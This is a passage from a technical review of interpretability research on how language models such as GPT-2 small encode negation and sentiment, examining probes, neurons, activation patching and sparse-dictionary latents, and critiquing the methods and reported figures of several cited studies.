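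Negated phrases might also lie along a direction of their own. For example, "good" could be at (1, 0) and "bad" at (−1, 0), with "not good" at (0, −1) and "not bad" at (0, 1). A probe trained only on plain phrases would find the first coordinate, which is zero for both negated phrases, so patching it from one to the other would change nothing. But the sum of the two coordinates is 1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for the other two, so a single direction separates positive from negative, and a probe trained on all four phrases would find it. Calling it the model's sentiment direction would also require showing that later layers use the sum. A dictionary might have separate latents for negated praise and negated complaint, with decoder vectors perpendicular to the direction derived from plain words. A search for latents aligned with that direction would miss them.

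If no linear readout works, the vector may contain w and n without their product. The four phrases then lie at the corners of a square, with the positive ones at opposite corners. One would expect this in an early layer, after attention has copied "not" and before an MLP has acted on it. But a model that classifies all four phrases correctly must have a nearly linear readout at the final layer, because it chooses between "Positive" and "Negative" by comparing two logits. These are linear functions of the final vector, apart from a normalization step.

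A dictionary could give a false positive here. An SAE's encoder contains a ReLU, so it can compute the same functions as neurons A and B. The SAE could have one latent that fires only on "not good" and another that fires only on "not bad", even if the model has not yet combined w and n. A linear probe on the latents would then classify all four phrases correctly, while a linear probe on h fails. Because the SAE would have computed the product itself, the probe's success would not show whether the model had.

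### Words that change sign in GPT-2 small

The most direct evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues, who tracked the sentiment activation of negated words through GPT-2 small. One of their texts was "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." Along a k-means direction from the first layer, "fail" and "doubt" began as negative and became positive after a few layers, while "like" went from positive to negative. The pattern was almost the same when they ran the sentences separately.

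They then measured the change at the negated word between layers 1 and 10 for 27 short examples. The results depended on how they had found the direction:

| Method | Activations that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

With 27 examples, 78% means 21 words and 96% means 26. The published version by Tigges and colleagues keeps only DAS, k-means and logistic regression, and describes the last column as relative to the initial sentiment activation. The 44% figure makes sense only as the size of the new, reversed value, because a value has to change by more than 100% of its initial size to cross zero. On that reading, negation flips the sign of the activation along both directions, leaving it slightly larger than its initial size along the DAS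 direction and less than half its initial size along the PCA direction.

These results support the first of the four possible findings, at least when the negation comes before the word. They include both positive and negative words, so a general drift towards one end of the axis can't explain them. But the experiment lacks a comparison with the same words in sentences without negation. If the first-layer direction represented something else by layer 10, unnegated words might change sign too, which could be checked with a sentence like "You always fail". The experiment also tests only whether the reversal can be read, since nobody patched the reversed value to see whether the model's answer changed with it.

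The choice of words also matters. A full reversal is correct for "fail" and "doubt", because someone who never fails succeeds and someone who does not doubt is sure. "Not terrible" is harder because it rules out one end of the scale but leaves the rest open. A model could do well on the 27 examples and still treat "not terrible" as praise.

### Neurons for "not hesitate" and "not bad"

Tigges and colleagues suspected that the MLPs do much of the reversing, and looked for neurons that write along the sentiment direction. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. For a small number of neurons in GPT-2 small, this vector was unusually close to the sentiment direction or its opposite. Several of these neurons responded to particular combinations of words:

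- One in layer 3 fires on "hesitate" after a negation.
- One in layer 5 fires on negative words after contractions such as "didn't" and "doesn't".
- One in layer 6 fires on "but" after "not bad".
- Another in layer 6 seems to fire on "however" and "on the other hand" after something negative.

The "hesitate" neuron works much like neuron B in the two-neuron scheme. The researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and traced the difference mainly to three earlier attention heads and the layer 2 MLP. One of the heads, in layer 1, attends from "hesitate" to the word just before it when that word is "not", but not when it is "always". Only a few neurons in the MLP mattered. One of them fires on words like "not" and "don't", and also on "hesitate" after "always", but not on "hesitate" after "not".

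Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They chose the neurons by the direction the neurons write in and did not switch them off, so how much the neurons contribute to the reversal is unknown. It is also unclear how general the mechanism behind the "not hesitate" neuron is. Phrases like "not hesitate" and "not bad" appear many times in GPT-2's training data, so the model could store the polarity of each one separately. A model that did this would pass the four-case test for familiar words and fail it for new ones. The layer 5 neuron is better evidence for a general rule, since it responds to negative words as a group.

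### Late layers or middle layers?

Two later studies of GPT-2 small seem to disagree about where negation takes effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) places negation, sarcasm and most other effects of context in the last four layers (8 to 11). *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) attributes negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6.

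Hatua trained a linear probe on the final layer to classify sentiment, and it was 95% accurate on held-out text. Hatua then patched activations between paired sentences, such as one with "nice" and one with "not nice", and measured how much the probe's output changed. Across 8,000 pairs, layers 0 to 3 accounted for 15% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 8 to 11 for 46%. Simple negation had its largest effect in the final layer, layer 11.

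This design favours late layers, because a patch closer to the probe changes the probe's input more directly. Suppose the patch replaces the residual stream at the token the probe reads, and all the relevant information reaches that token in layers 4 to 6. Patching would then have no effect in layers 0 to 3, perhaps 30% of the full effect in layer 4 and 70% in layer 5, and the full effect from layer 6 onwards. Layers 8 to 11 would account for 57% of the total, although they only pass the result along. Hatua's 46% is therefore compatible with a reversal in the middle layers. The increase in the effect from one layer to the next would be more informative than the layer where it is largest.

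The negation pairs raise two further problems. "The movie was not good" has one more word than "The movie was good", and Hatua doesn't explain how tokens are matched for patching. If they are matched by position, the vector for "not" replaces the vector for "good". The simple negation examples also all start with a positive word, so a probe could handle them by treating "not" as a negative word, which a sum can do. The study includes pairs with "wasn't bad at all", but these add "actually decent", which shows the sentiment by itself.

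Some of the reported totals also conflict. Hatua describes 14 types of context in one place and 15 in another. Hatua also reports that seven types have their largest effect in layers 0 to 2, and that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the top three for 13 of 15 types, which can't both be true by the same measure. The evidence that early layers represent the polarity of individual words is more consistent, and it fits Tigges and colleagues' observation that negated words start with their usual polarity.

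Al Mofael and colleagues used 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation such as "not", "never" or "can't". They measured the model's response with what they call the Negation Effect Score (NES):

NES = log P(target after the plain text) − log P(target after the negated text)

They count a negative NES as success and a positive one as failure, which is backwards for their sentences. For example, a model that handles "not" correctly should assign "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which makes the score positive. The last column below converts the average scores into probability ratios.

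| Type of sentence | Mean NES | Reported failure rate | Target after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.04 | 100% | 7.7 times less likely |
| Likes | 3.76 | 100% | 43 times less likely |
| Abilities | 0.96 | 60% | 2.6 times less likely |
| Vehicles | −2.26 | 25% | 9.6 times more likely |

By the formula, GPT-2 responds correctly to negation every time for the two types with a 100% failure rate. Vehicles, the supposed best case, is the one where "not" makes the target more likely. Even a positive score doesn't prove understanding, since a model could assign a lower probability to any particular noun after "not".

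The same problem affects the results for attention heads. Al Mofael and colleagues patched activations from plain sentences into the negated ones and looked for heads that raised the score. Patching doesn't alter the run on the plain sentence, so a higher score means the target became less likely after the negated text. If a head carried the signal from "not", replacing its output should have made the target more likely again and brought the score closer to zero. They describe the rise as a drift towards the affirmative reading, which contradicts their formula.

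The researchers also set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, and the score rose again. Taken literally, this means the heads normally support the target and counteract the negation. The researchers suggest that the heads may encode a preference for affirmative statements. If so, inserting activations from the plain sentences should have helped the target, but it hurt the target further. The labels and interventions would agree if the formula had the opposite sign. However, the paper also states the formula in words, and with the opposite sign, "not" would make the right country nearly eight times more likely.

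On a separate set of 360 pairs, zeroing the heads lowered the mean score only from 0.762 to 0.755, which is weak evidence. The main experiments also concern what someone can or cannot do, and of the eight sentence types, only the one about likes is close to sentiment. Because random heads had little effect, the study shows that certain heads in layers 4 to 6 affect the model's predictions in negated sentences, but it doesn't show that they reverse polarity. The better reason to look in the middle of GPT-2 is that the neurons Tigges and colleagues found are in layers 3 to 6.

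### Negation in sparse dictionaries

Researchers have found latents for negation itself in several dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, lists one in a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream entering layer 7 of GPT-2 small. This latent, automatically labelled "phrases indicating negation or contradiction", is active on about 0.15% of tokens and raises the scores of "necessarily", "exactly" and "uncommon". Another latent in that dictionary has the same label, is active on 0.10% of tokens, and raises the scores of "advisable", "uncommon" and "easy".

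These words often come right after "not", so both latents probably fire on the negation and help predict what follows. If so, they represent something like n. They can't represent the polarity of the phrase, because the model has not yet seen the word that "not" applies to.

In newer models, a single latent for negation can have a strong effect. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for latents that were more active on negated sentences than on matching plain ones. They then added or subtracted one latent's decoder vector while a model translated. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, this inserted or removed a negation in more than 90% of translations from English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The Llama-3.1-8B latent had a weaker effect, especially for Vietnamese. The Gemma latent is active on words such as "not", the Llama latent on words in a negated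 context, and the Qwen latent on both.

So a dictionary can recover n as a single direction, and changing that direction changes the meaning of the output. But translation doesn't require the product wn, as sentiment classification does. A model can translate "He is not happy with the price" by translating "not" and "happy" separately, without ever representing that the sentence is a complaint.

Zhou and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B to look for latents that represent the result of a negation. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, they found a latent that promotes "Windows". They examined about 20 prompts, with 50 latents for each, and found helpful, interpretable latents for only eight prompts. For the others, either they could not interpret the latents or the effect came from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.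 Such reconstruction failures could also affect sentiment, because a dictionary could represent "not" and "good" well but lose the model's representation of their combined meaning.

*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) compared GPT-2 small with the much larger Gemma-2-27B. GPT-2 was close to chance on artificial logic tests and seemed to rely on which words were present, regardless of how they combined. The researchers tested Gemma with made-up words so that it couldn't draw on familiar phrases. They found a small set of latents in layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and could invert the model's logical conclusion by changing these latents.

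The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the sign changes that Tigges and colleagues saw in the same model. The tasks differ, though, and GPT-2 may have learned the meanings of "never fail" and "don't doubt" without learning a rule that works for unfamiliar words. The neuron specific to "not hesitate" would be consistent with this. In that case, the sentiment direction would still represent phrase polarity linearly, but GPT-2 would compute that polarity from many learned word combinations.

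Nobody seems to have published a test of sentiment latents on negated phrases. Existing scores can't replace such a test, because a latent that only detected positive words would also score well on most reviews. If a latent's activation stayed high on "not good", it would be detecting only the positive word at that token, however closely its decoder vector matched s.
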